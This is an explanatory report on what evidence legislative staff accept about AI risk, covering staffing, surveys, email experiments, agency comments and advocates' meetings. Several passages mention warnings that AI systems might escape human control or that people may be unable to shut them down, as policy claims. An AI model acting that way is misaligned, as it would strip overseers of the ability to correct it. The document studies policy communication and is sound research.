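# What legislative staff accept as evidence about AI risk

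## Who legislative staff are and how a claim about AI reaches them

Legislative staff work for a member, committee or party group of a legislature. They research issues, draft bills, give advice and handle constituents' problems. Legislators vote on far more subjects than one person can follow, so much of what they know about any subject comes through their staff. Since 2023, staff have had to deal with a growing number of claims about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Some concern harm that has already happened, such as injury to a child who used a chatbot. Others concern harm that may happen in the future, such as AI helping someone build a biological weapon or people losing control of very capable systems. Staff can't check claims about future harm against a record of past cases, so they have to decide what else to accept as evidence.

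### Personal offices and committees

A personal office serves one member of Congress on every subject. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted the entries in the House telephone directory and found an average of 15 staff per member, about eight in Washington and seven in the home district. The eight in Washington include a chief of staff, a scheduler and press staff, which leaves a few people to work on legislation.

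The chief of staff runs the office and is the member's most senior adviser. The legislative director plans the member's legislative work and reviews what the other policy staff write. Legislative assistants each cover a set of subjects, and they follow bills, meet outside groups, write memos and recommend votes on those subjects. Legislative correspondents, often in their first job on Capitol Hill, research and draft replies to constituents' letters. The Senate Employment Office, which describes these duties for job seekers, cautions that every office sets its own structure. Many offices also host fellows, who come from outside for a limited period and usually rank near the bottom. A fellow whom the member trusts as the expert on a subject can still have a lot of influence on it.

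Few of these staff can specialise. The Congressional Research Service analysed 1,377 job advertisements from members' offices for *Congressional Staff* (2025) and found that a legislative assistant might cover between one and nine issues. Many of the advertisements asked for no more than two years' experience in Congress. The person who covers AI may therefore also cover health care and farm policy. Their working week can reach 50 or 60 hours when Congress is in session.

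Committee staff work for the committee's chair or its senior minority member, and only on the committee's subject. They choose witnesses, draft the questions that members ask at hearings and write much of the text of bills. The Senate Employment Office suggests three to five years of policy experience or more for a professional post on a committee, and eight to ten for the staff director. An outsider with a technical claim will usually find better-informed listeners on committee staff, but there are fewer of them than there used to be. House committees employed 1,891 people in 1977 and 1,170 in 2023, by Petersen's count. Most of the drop came between 1994 and 1995, when the number fell from 1,947 to 1,258. Personal offices had about as many staff in 2023 as in 1977.

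Teams in the United Kingdom are smaller still. A member of Parliament (MP) typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and members of the House of Lords often have fewer or none. The estimate comes from *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* by García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI. García Martínez is an outsider to these offices but had spent months arranging meetings with them.

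### From an email to a bill, or to nothing

Suppose a researcher at a non-profit believes that within a few years people may be unable to correct or shut down some AI systems, a situation known as loss of control. The researcher emails the staffer who covers technology and asks for a meeting. Cold emails like this can work. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, an advocate writing as Orpheus, who went to Washington in 2023, recalls that a short mass email got a good response at a time when offices were curious about AI but knew little about it. At this point the staffer risks only some time, but time is scarce. The MIT Communication Lab, which coaches scientists and engineers, notes that staff see constituents and lobbyists all day, and advises scientists and engineers to show why the matter concerns this office in particular.

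The American Historical Association (2026) tells its members that they will almost certainly meet a staffer rather than the member of Congress. *Effective Meetings with Policymakers*, from the American Physical Society, gives 30 minutes as the usual limit. The visitor gives a briefing, makes an "ask" (a specific request, such as support for a bill) and hands over a "leave-behind", normally one page. Staff seldom commit to anything. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, prepares its volunteers for a staffer who cannot speak for the member and promises to get back to them. This caution is reasonable because a legislative assistant represents the member in the room, and a visitor may repeat outside whatever the assistant agrees to. If the assistant endorses the warning about loss of control and it turns out to be badly founded, the member has to disown either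 the claim or the assistant.

A staffer who thinks a visitor's warning about AI is worth passing on writes it into a memo or mentions it before a hearing. The warning then becomes the office's own advice, and in many offices the legislative director has also approved it. A member who repeats a wrong figure in public will want to know who supplied it. The staffer needs the member to trust the next memo too, and so has good reason to tone a claim down, attach a well-known name to it, or leave it out. This is an inference from the duties of the job, and an office with a forgiving member may behave quite differently.

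The memo may lead to a question at a hearing, a bill or nothing. A question commits the member to little, because the member can raise the possibility of loss of control without asserting it and a witness has to supply the answer. The risk is that another witness dismisses the idea on the public record. A bill is a much larger commitment, because its sponsor does assert something and staff must then defend the definitions, the cost and the underlying facts to other offices, committee lawyers and the companies the bill would regulate. A claim that turns out to be wrong at this stage embarrasses everyone who signed on to the bill.

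The most common outcome is that nothing happens, partly because most bills die anyway. Passing on a false alarm is also riskier for a staffer than ignoring a true warning, because the staffer's memo is a record of the mistake. Staff in hundreds of other offices will have ignored the same warning, and probably nobody will ever know that the email arrived. This difference alone would make offices slow to act on forecasts of rare disasters, even if every staffer were open-minded.

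### Why Congress depends on outsiders

In 1972 Congress created its own expert body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), to give early indications of the good and bad effects of new technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office. The OTA produced about 750 publications, and its reports set out options rather than recommendations. Congress stopped funding it in 1995 as part of a drive for smaller government, and it closed on 29 September, as the office's own *The OTA Legacy* records. When it closed, it had around 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

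Accounts differ on why the Office of Technology Assessment closed. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, reports that critics thought its studies were too slow for the pace of legislation, were sometimes biased, and duplicated work done elsewhere. Erica Goldman argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that the office had earned the trust of both parties and closed because too few members ever used it. Faster answers would fix the problem of slowness, but if Goldman is right, a new office will also need members who want to use it.

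The latest attempt at a revival focuses mainly on speed. In October 2026, four Democratic representatives and one Republican introduced a bill for a Congressional Office of Technology that would have to answer questions within two weeks. The bill specifies no funding, and similar bills failed in earlier Congresses (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). Sean Casten, one of the sponsors, explained the need by saying he is confident judging energy technologies but not cybersecurity or gene drives (Rep. Don Beyer's office, 2026, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*).

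Congress still has support agencies. Their analysts must be nonpartisan, and staff of both parties trust their work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' requests for background. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that had grown from 49 people to 157 by August 2023. Both agencies are nonetheless much smaller than they were. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, calculated in 2023 that the Research Service lost more than 27 percent of its employees from 1994 to 2015 and the Accountability Office nearly 35 percent. Among congressional staff themselves, only 2 percent hold a doctorate.

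Outsiders fill the gap, and some of them are selling something. The Brennan Center describes a "virtual" border fence of sensors, radars and cameras, on which Congress spent nearly $1 billion between 2005 and 2011. Boeing, the contractor, assured Congress in 2007 that the fence used proven technology. Signs of trouble were visible that same year, but apparently nobody raised them in oversight, and the government cancelled the project in 2011. The unchecked claim was a reassurance from a large, respectable company. An evidentiary standard, meaning what a person requires before accepting a claim or acting on it, would catch such a case only if it applied to reassurances as strictly as to warnings.

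The same dependence exists with AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that staff come for help with a single instruction, that the boss "wants to do something on AI" (*How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, 2026). AI companies are willing to brief them. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google spent $16.5 million, across all their interests, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $6 million.

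Fellowships are one way to bring technical expertise into Congress. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices and has run an AI Safety Fellowship, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. When an outsider brings a technical claim to a congressional office, a fellow may be the only person there who can understand the paper behind it. Critics object that such programmes often have ties to the technology industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, broadly welcomes them but asks in the Transformer article why Congress borrows talent it could hire.

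### True, our business, defensible

A speculative claim here is one about a harm that has not yet occurred, supported by forecasts, extrapolation or expert judgement. Speculative claims can turn out to be true. Before 2020, for example, a warning that a new virus would soon shut down much of the world was speculative.

Staff can ask whether a claim about AI is true, whether it is the office's business, and whether the member could defend acting on it. The answers often differ. Many of the staffers Orpheus met seemed to find extinction from AI a real concern and were glad that someone else was working on it, which suggests they did not see it as their own office's business. A claim about jobs in the member's district may plainly be the office's business even when it is hard to know whether the claim is true. On the third question, García Martínez observes that a parliamentarian who backs a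 campaign must be able to explain why in their own words, to constituents and colleagues, so even an accurate argument is of little use to a politician who cannot repeat it.

Scholars of science policy use a similar division. Goldman cites work by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice shapes decisions only when it is credible, salient (relevant to the decision at hand) and legitimate (produced by a fair process). They also found that efforts to raise one of these qualities usually lower the others. For example, a briefer who rewrites a forecast around one district's hospitals makes it more relevant, but often cuts the qualifications that made it credible.

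The best-known speculative claim about AI is the one-sentence extinction statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center said it had verified signatures by email or personal contact, and acknowledged that no leader of Meta had signed. The list in its *Statement on AI Risk* also includes Ted Lieu, a sitting member of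 the House.

The sentence contains no mechanism, date or probability. As evidence that the risk is real, it offers only the testimony of well-qualified people who take the risk seriously. It is more useful to a staffer who has to defend the claim, because Hinton's name carries weight in a memo where an unknown visitor's would not. Its weakness is that some signatories run companies that may profit when people believe their products are immensely powerful, an objection parliamentarians have raised with García Martínez.

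### What the records can show

Staff's own accounts are the most direct evidence of how offices judge claims about AI, but current staff seldom publish their reasoning, and former staff rely on memory. Official letters and hearing transcripts preserve exact words. However, the reasons an office gives publicly may not be the ones that persuaded it. Surveys put the same question to many staff at once, though researchers have to trust the answers. In experiments, researchers send offices different versions of a message and compare the responses. This lets them observe behaviour, but opening an email takes much less commitment than sponsoring a bill.

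Much of the material on AI risk specifically comes from advocates' recollections. An advocate can accurately report what a staffer asked and promised, but never sees the memo or the legislative director's comments on it, and never learns why the office dropped the matter. These accounts also leave out the offices that did not reply.

Orpheus in Washington and García Martínez in the UK both warn that staff and parliamentarians are habitually polite and will not tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. Thanks and interested questions are therefore almost useless as a measure of persuasion. Both advocates look instead at what an office does afterwards, such as introducing a colleague, sharing a draft or publicly supporting a campaign. Some of these actions require much more commitment than others. An introduction takes one email, while a member who signs a public statement may have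 to defend it at the next election.

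## What surveys and experiments have measured

In email experiments, researchers randomly assign legislators to receive different versions of a message, so a clear difference in response between the groups probably comes from the message. Most of these experiments have taken place in state legislatures, because the United States has more than 7,000 state legislators and only 535 voting members of Congress.

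### Stories against expert information

Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe an experiment on AI that they also reported in the *Policy Studies Journal*. In late 2021 the two political scientists, both at Purdue University, worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators, using six versions of the message. The control version gave only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website. Some versions told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave neutral facts about AI with a fact sheet. Some emails covered economic and geopolitical effects, and others covered social and ethical ones. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that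 December.

Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Engagement was 30 percent higher among legislators who received a story than among those who received the control email. Neutral facts were about as effective as stories, so starting a briefing with a case seems to get an office's attention about as well as starting with a fact sheet. Legislators of both parties were as interested in social and ethical effects as in economic ones.

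The experiment measured only attention, though. The 30 percent is a relative increase, so if 20 in every 1,000 legislators had responded to the control email, 26 would have responded to a story. A click takes a second and may come from an opponent who wants to see what the other side is sending, while a legislator who already agrees may not click. Even a written reply can mean little. In a separate experiment, state legislators answered 17.3 percent of constituent emails written by people and 15.4 percent of those generated by GPT-3, an early language model, as Blackwood (2023) reports in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*.

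The experiment also compared two ways of presenting a subject, not stronger and weaker evidence for the same claim. The story about Williams described a real arrest, whereas a story about people losing control of an AI system in 2030 would have to be invented, and a legislator might treat it quite differently.

Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more, and so did legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most and are the hardest to reach by email.

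Stories have also done well on other subjects. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials on substance use, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails. The recipients included federal and state policymakers. However, the researchers chose recipients who already championed the issue, so the trials can't show how an indifferent office would respond to a story.

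### From opening an email to asking for advice

Very few offices do more than click a link in an email. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) emailed state legislators about child abuse and other harmful childhood experiences, which raise the risk of mental illness and addiction later in life. The first of their two emails reached 6,509 legislators in March 2021.

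The researchers randomly divided the 50 states into three groups and emailed their legislators. Legislators in the first group received figures for their own state and an estimate of what child maltreatment cost its public services. The second group received the state figures without the costs, and the third received only national figures. Each email linked to a one-page brief and ended with an offer of advice from the lead researcher. An invisible image in the email recorded when someone opened it.

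| Version of the first email | Opened it | Clicked on the brief | Asked for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State figures and costs | 22.8% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| State figures only | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| National figures only | 18.5% | 2.9% | 0.2% |

Purtle and colleagues found that more legislators' offices opened an email when its subject line mentioned economic impact, but no more of them clicked on the brief. In all, 1,220 offices opened the email, 208 clicked on the brief and 16 asked for advice. The cost figures would have seemed effective if the study had counted only openings.

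The cost figures also raised open rates only among Democrats. Among Democrats, 28.4 percent opened the email with costs and 19.3 percent opened the email with national figures. Among Republicans, the shares were 17.4 and 17.8 percent. Yet in a 2017 survey of state legislators, Republicans had been especially likely to call economic evidence important, so what legislators say they want from evidence may be a poor guide to what they read. Republicans were also less likely to open an email with figures for their own state than one with national figures, which contradicts the usual advice to make a message local. Purtle and colleagues had expected the opposite and could not explain the result.

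These differences are less certain than the table suggests. Legislators in the same state tend to behave alike, so 50 randomly assigned states provide much less information than 6,509 randomly assigned people would. When Purtle and colleagues allowed for this, the differences in opening rates were no longer statistically significant. They also could not tell whether a legislator or an aide had opened the email.

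Political scientist Adam Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) reports on a field experiment in one state legislature that gave legislators policy research on pending proposals at random and measured the positions they took rather than their clicks. His dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), treats staff briefings, cues from colleagues, and group discussion as three things that help legislators take positions. This work comes closer than any email experiment to testing what a staffer's memo does. But a briefing on a pending bill mostly explains what the bill would do, while someone warning about loss of control first has to convince the listener that there is a problem.

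The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes research on legislators who join a new committee mid-term. The colleagues who usually cosponsor bills with them start voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. If this also happens with AI, a briefer who convinces one well-informed member may influence several others who were never briefed. An experiment that tracks only the people who received a message would miss that influence.

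### What congressional staff say they need

Researchers can survey congressional staff directly, but few staff respond. Reports on Congress's lack of expertise, including the Brennan Center's, quote a 2016 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonpartisan non-profit that trains congressional offices. *State of the Congress* (Goldschmidt, 2017) reports that 184 senior staff responded, and about 130 of them answered the questions on expertise. Access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise was "very important" to 81 percent, and 24 percent were "very satisfied" with it.

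The gap between those figures makes staff look less satisfied than they were. Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem* reports that another 44 percent were somewhat satisfied and 19 percent were dissatisfied. The question also covered only expertise "within the legislative branch", such as the Congressional Research Service, so the answers are weak evidence of whether staff want more briefings from outsiders. Staff were much less happy about time, with only 6 percent very satisfied that members had enough time and resources to understand and deliberate on policy. Checking a warning about AI takes some of that limited time.

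In the Foundation's later survey, the share of senior staff who were very satisfied with nonpartisan expertise rose by 20 percentage points between 2022 and 2023 (Goldschmidt, 2024, *State of the Congress 2024*). The Foundation attributes much of the rise to House committees that worked on modernising Congress. But only 138 of the more than 2,700 staff it invited completed the survey, and 57 percent of respondents were Democrats, so some of the rise may reflect who answered.

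A survey by CNCT Capitol Pulse found that 57 percent of House and Senate aides preferred a "reasonable combination" of federal and state AI rules to a single federal mandate. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) takes the figure from a HillFaith report and gives no sample size. The question was about who should regulate AI, so the result does not show which warnings staff believe. An aide who thinks most of the warnings are exaggerated could still want states to keep their power to make rules.

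### Credibility, timing and party

The Brennan Center cites a study in which even the staffers with the strongest ideological views trusted Congress's support agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared those views. Staff may therefore be more likely to believe a claim about AI if it appears in a paragraph of a Congressional Research Service report than if a think tank that shares their views backs it. They still use such think tanks. Kevin Kosar, who moved from the Research Service to the American Enterprise Institute, told the Center that people on the right now come to him because they know the Institute is on the right.

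Staff also want evidence that arrives in time and is short enough to use. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center found that much of the advice Congress receives could be more timely, concise and tailored to its needs.

One study cited by the Brennan Center found that bills containing research language were 2.2 times more likely than others to pass out of committee and 82 percent more likely to become law. This correlation doesn't establish that adding research language helps a bill pass. Sponsors with experienced staff and a real chance of success are probably more likely to write such bills, and a committee may add the research language while improving a bill it already intends to pass.

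Each party also tends to cite its own research. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite an analysis by Alexander Furnas and colleagues of the science that congressional committees and think tanks refer to. Only 5 percent of the papers were cited by both sides. A House subcommittee hearing in 2017 shows how this can happen. Three of the witnesses doubted the scientific consensus on climate change, and a Democratic staffer who worked on the hearing told the Brennan Center that the response was to look for the loudest and most prolific opposing witness. In a hearing like that, a cautious expert is at a disadvantage with both sides.

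In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (January 2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff combine a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They conclude that early AI bills won support from both parties partly because legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts, especially academics, and because sponsors avoided subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions. This became harder as AI was drawn into those subjects and lobbying became better organised. The case studies carry more weight than the survey, which was conducted in late 2021 and early 2022 and received replies from 129 offices, a response rate of about 2 percent.

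The trust in academics described above may have weakened since. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that state legislators take their priorities from national politicians as well as from constituents, and that the most politically engaged partisans in their states have more influence than others. If national leaders take opposite sides on a warning about AI, an office may judge the warning by who supports it before anyone looks at the evidence.

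### Why agencies need a written record

Federal agencies work under a more formal standard. When Congress passes a law in general terms, agencies often fill in the details with binding rules. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them before it issues the final version.

Companies and other groups can use these comments later if they take the agency to court, because the comments put data and studies on the public record (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011, *Rulemaking in the Shade*). Suppose an agency proposes that AI developers test their models for the ability to help people build weapons, and a developer submits data suggesting that the tests don't work. If the agency adopts the rule without answering, the developer can point to the unanswered data in court. The agency therefore needs a written reason for everything it decides,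 including setting a comment aside.

The Environmental Protection Agency asks people commenting on a proposal to support their claims with sound reasoning, scientific evidence or an account of how the proposal will affect them. It also asks them to give specific examples and describe any assumptions. A forecast can meet this standard if the commenter explains what it is based on.

Legislative staff, unlike agencies, don't have to justify their advice with evidence on a public record. A memo to a member is usually private, and a member may vote for a bill because of one family's story. Courts can strike down an unconstitutional law, but they don't ordinarily review the quality of the staff work behind it. Legislative offices seldom write down what evidence they require, though the House Science Committee did in its letter on AI safety research. Forty pages of references therefore suit an agency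 better than a staffer, while a moving story alone is not enough for an agency.

Tran and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments about AI that people sent to federal agencies on 40 proposals and requests for information. They kept 2,664 after removing mass mailings, comments shorter than two pages and some other material. They used language models to extract the references and checked samples by hand. The table compares the number of sources each type of commenter cited with the number businesses cited, for comments of equal length.

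| Type of commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times | 8.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times | 2.8 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | 1.1 times | 3.3 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times | 0.5 times |

Three of the differences could be due to chance: universities' and government bodies' use of legal sources, and trade associations' use of research. Businesses relied mainly on websites, which Tran and colleagues note fits poorly with the AI industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking". Trade associations, which usually speak for businesses, cited law and government documents much more often than businesses did, so businesses may be leaving the formal argument to their associations.

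Recent preprints, which had not yet gone through peer review, made up 41.9 percent of the citations to research, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. More than half of the commenters in the analysis cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 54.8 percent of all self-citations. These 38 included companies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations.

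Tran and colleagues interpret these patterns using political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between an "honest broker," who widens a decision-maker's range of options, and an "issue advocate," who narrows it. They classify civil society groups as honest brokers and businesses as issue advocates. Citation counts are weak evidence for this classification, because a campaign group can cite fifty sources that all support the same position, and the researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources. The two-page minimum also removed 8,327 short comments from individuals, so the results show little about how people describe harm in their own words.

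Citations also don't show what persuaded an agency. Tran and colleagues summarise two relevant studies. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. But Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping to their own policy. An agency's careful reply to a comment, like a staffer's thanks, may therefore not show that the evidence persuaded anyone.

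Agencies can also skip public notice and comment, which leaves the public no formal chance to put evidence on the record before a rule is final. In the first six months of the second Trump administration, six science agencies issued roughly 600 final rules, 182 of them without notice and comment, according to *Access Denied* (Minovi, 2025), a report from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

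### The experiment nobody above has run

None of these studies varied the strength of a single claim about AI risk. An experimenter could tell some offices that a few researchers worry about losing control of advanced AI, others that many leading researchers consider this a serious danger, and a third group that it will happen within five years unless Congress acts. Comparing the responses would show whether cautious wording makes staff trust a warning or ignore it.

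Congress is probably too small for an email experiment to settle this. If an experimenter sent a weaker claim to half of the 535 offices and a stronger claim to the other half, and offices clicked at the rate Purtle and colleagues saw, the weaker claim would get about nine clicks. Even if the stronger claim doubled the rate, the difference between 17 clicks and nine would not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Offices also talk to one another, and some would soon discover that the same organisation was making different claims. Sending any of them a deliberately exaggerated warning would be dishonest and could damage the sender's reputation.

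A more practical design would ask current or former staff to read short memos that differ only in how strongly they state the claim, and to say which they would pass on to a member. Researchers could also vary the name at the top of the memo, because in real meetings it is hard to separate the effects of the speaker and the claim. Staff would still be predicting their own behavior, and the Republican legislators who said they valued economic evidence show that such predictions can be unreliable.

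## Meetings with congressional staff since 2023

Advocates have to choose how strongly to warn congressional staff about AI risk, and a few have published accounts of their meetings. Akash Wasil, who writes as Orpheus, published the fullest one, covering 50 to 70 meetings in May and June 2023. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a campaign group founded that June, has described another 406 meetings. Wasil and CAIP both wanted offices to act, so their accounts need checking against those of people who worked in Congress. Serena Booth and Kiri Wagstaff, two computer scientists who became Senate advisers in 2023, have described some of what they saw there.

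### Wasil's meetings

Wasil had no real policy background. He had started at the Center for AI Safety in March 2023 and was helping it respond to a request for comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. He wanted to know what Congress would think of the ideas in that response, which included licensing the most advanced AI. Before going to Washington, he consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI policy. Few people in that field had spoken to congressional staff about AI risk, and one prominent figure told him not to go.

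He sent a short email to staff who covered technology policy. Most of the staff he met were legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, with a few legislative directors. By his account in the dialogue by Orpheus and hath, he usually began by asking whether they had questions, and they usually preferred him to start. He introduced the Center, explained that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, and outlined his policy ideas. After the extinction statement came out on 30 May, he mentioned that too. He had helped draft it and had not expected it to matter much.

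Many of the questions were basic, such as what a large language model was, how it differed from other kinds of AI, and how many companies were building the most advanced systems. Some staff wanted to hear more about extinction, while others raised subjects he had not come to discuss, such as deepfakes. Staff also asked how the government could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. They could ask this without doubting the warning, because the question is about the downsides of acting on it.

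Many staff also asked whether he had draft legislation, particularly for the licensing system. He had no draft, but he sent everyone he had met the Center's response to the agency once it was finished. It was more than 20 pages long, and he later wished it had been much shorter. He also wished he had carried a printed one-page summary from the start instead of from about halfway through. A draft bill helps staffers, who have several other subjects to cover, because its author has already decided which companies it covers, which agency enforces it and what happens to a company that refuses to comply.

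### Believing a risk and working on it

Wasil had expected staff to laugh at the idea of human extinction, but few did. Most had no strong opinion about AI risk, and some volunteered that they already worried about machines like Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Only about 10 percent of the offices told him their member was very interested and was thinking of introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's. He counted about four staffers who cared deeply about extinction risk and could help move legislation, or roughly one for every 15 meetings. He estimated these figures from memory, and offices with no interest in AI probably never answered his email, so the share of interested staff and offices across Congress may have been lower.

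Wasil was struck by how rarely people who came to believe that something threatened human survival went on to think that they should work on it. Legislative assistants don't choose their office's priorities, and he guessed that each assistant had about a hundred. Half an hour with a well-informed visitor may be enough to make a staffer believe a warning. But to spend the member's time on it, the staffer also needs a bill, a reason why this member should lead on it, and some prospect of success, and more evidence about the danger doesn't provide any of these.

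Wasil concluded that his main effect on most offices was to move AI risk up a long list of priorities. He thought most of the trip's value came from finding the few allies and getting to know them.

### The missing committees

A reader who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 objected that the dialogue never mentioned committees or their chairs. The reader argued that a minority of members hold most of the power in Congress, and that the weakest members are the easiest to meet because part of their staff's job is to make visitors feel heard. If so, Wasil's warm reception may show only that the offices of less powerful members are willing to respond to emails.

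In reply, Wasil agreed that committees are extremely important, especially for anyone promoting a particular bill. The chair largely decides which bills a committee discusses, and many bills die because nobody on the committee treats them as a priority. He added that AI bills are hard to place because no committee is dedicated to AI, but he thought an advocate could narrow the likely committees to between one and three in each chamber. He did not say how many of his own meetings were with offices on those committees, which is the figure needed to test the objection.

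The objection goes too far if it means that junior staff in members' offices have no power. Axios' *Republican AI staffers to watch* (2023) named two people leading AI work for Senator Todd Young, whom Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had asked to help write AI legislation. One was Young's legislative director. The other, Dan Cheever, was a legislative assistant, the same rank as many of the people Wasil met, and had handled Young's Commerce Committee work for nearly four years. Cheever's influence depended on which senator he worked for. The critic also admitted not knowing how Congress makes AI policy, having moved to foreign policy some years earlier.

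### What Wasil played down

Wasil's main regret about the content of his briefings is that he seldom made loss of control the focus. He included it in a longer list of threats, which he remembers drew on an overview by Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director. The overview covers rogue AI alongside risks that sound less speculative, such as malicious use. Wasil would probably emphasize loss of control more if he gave the briefings again.

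This limits what Wasil's meetings can show, because a staffer can take "global security risks" to mean familiar threats such as terrorists, hackers or China. The open-mindedness he encountered was mostly toward that broad warning, and we can't tell from his account how the same people would have responded to a 30-minute case that AI systems might escape human control. Some staffers mentioned Skynet unprompted, which suggests that he may have been too cautious, though joking about a film doesn't commit them to a position.

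He partly blamed the AI policy community in Washington, where he felt pressure to say what would be well received rather than what he believed. He accepted that some people there would lose credibility by being fully direct, but thought the community had taken this reasonable worry much too far.

### The Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings

CAIP was more direct. It told Congress that it wanted binding safety law to prevent catastrophe, and it brought the text of a bill, first published in April 2024. *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)*, a 2025 fundraising appeal, reports 406 congressional meetings in under two years. The count includes repeat meetings, because the group tried to see most of the staff responsible for AI about once a quarter. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, wrote the appeal when the group had 30 days of funding left.

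Green-Lowe was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks to the public, or had never heard the argument made calmly and simply. He gives no number, and he had a reason to notice ignorance because he was raising funds to educate Congress. But Wasil had found the same lack of basic knowledge in 2023, when it was less surprising. By Green-Lowe's account, it persisted among staffers who handled AI for their offices, well after the extinction statement had made the news. Green-Lowe's group also held panels on subjects that staff already followed, such as AI and music or AI and education, mainly to meet staffers who would not otherwise have known the group existed.

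The group's experience also suggests that staff judge a warning partly by the request that comes with it. When its advocates proposed a ban or pause on research into superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), they got blank stares and the meeting soon ended. When they warned of the same danger but proposed compulsory safety audits, carried out by private firms and checked by a small government office, staff were interested and invited them back to meet more senior colleagues. Still, this is one group's impression, and Green-Lowe was using it to explain to potential donors why CAIP did not campaign for a pause.

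One of the most common questions in these meetings was what some other group thought of the proposal. Most offices want to support only bills that might pass, and the views of industry, academics or copyright holders help a staffer judge a bill's chances in a way that evidence about AI can't. This may also explain why a bill suffers when few groups endorse it. CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing a 2024 bill to fund customer checks at laboratories that sell synthetic DNA, and Green-Lowe feared that members would take the lack of other supporters as a sign that experts did not see the risk as important.

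Green-Lowe concedes that almost any group can get a meeting or two with a junior correspondent, because refusing gives more offence than listening. He considers it better evidence that his group met repeatedly with legislative directors and committee lawyers, and that three congressional offices accepted its edits to their bills. Some edits gave a safety office more power, and others protected its officials' financial independence. He would not name the congressional offices, so outsiders cannot check the claim. None of the three bills became law.

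Green-Lowe's most useful evidence for outsiders comes from two public, non-binding reports on AI that Congress produced during those two years. By his account, the words "existential" and "alignment" (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) appear only in two footnotes, both of which dismiss existential risk as lacking rigorous evidence. He says a few members and many staff had pushed for a fuller treatment. If that is right, a good number of people in Congress took the warning seriously in private but could not get it into a text that both parties had to sign.

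### A bill from inside a senator's office

In August 2023, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) recruited six specialists for year-long AI fellowships in the Senate. Offices evidently felt the need was urgent. Wagstaff, who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, was interviewed on 15 August, had an offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August. Akin's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* lists the six placements as the offices of two Republican and three Democratic senators, and the Senate Banking Committee. The fellows were temporary specialists, and their experience may not match that of career staff. Nickelson points out in *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* that fellows' experience also varies with the chamber, the office and the freedom a member allows.

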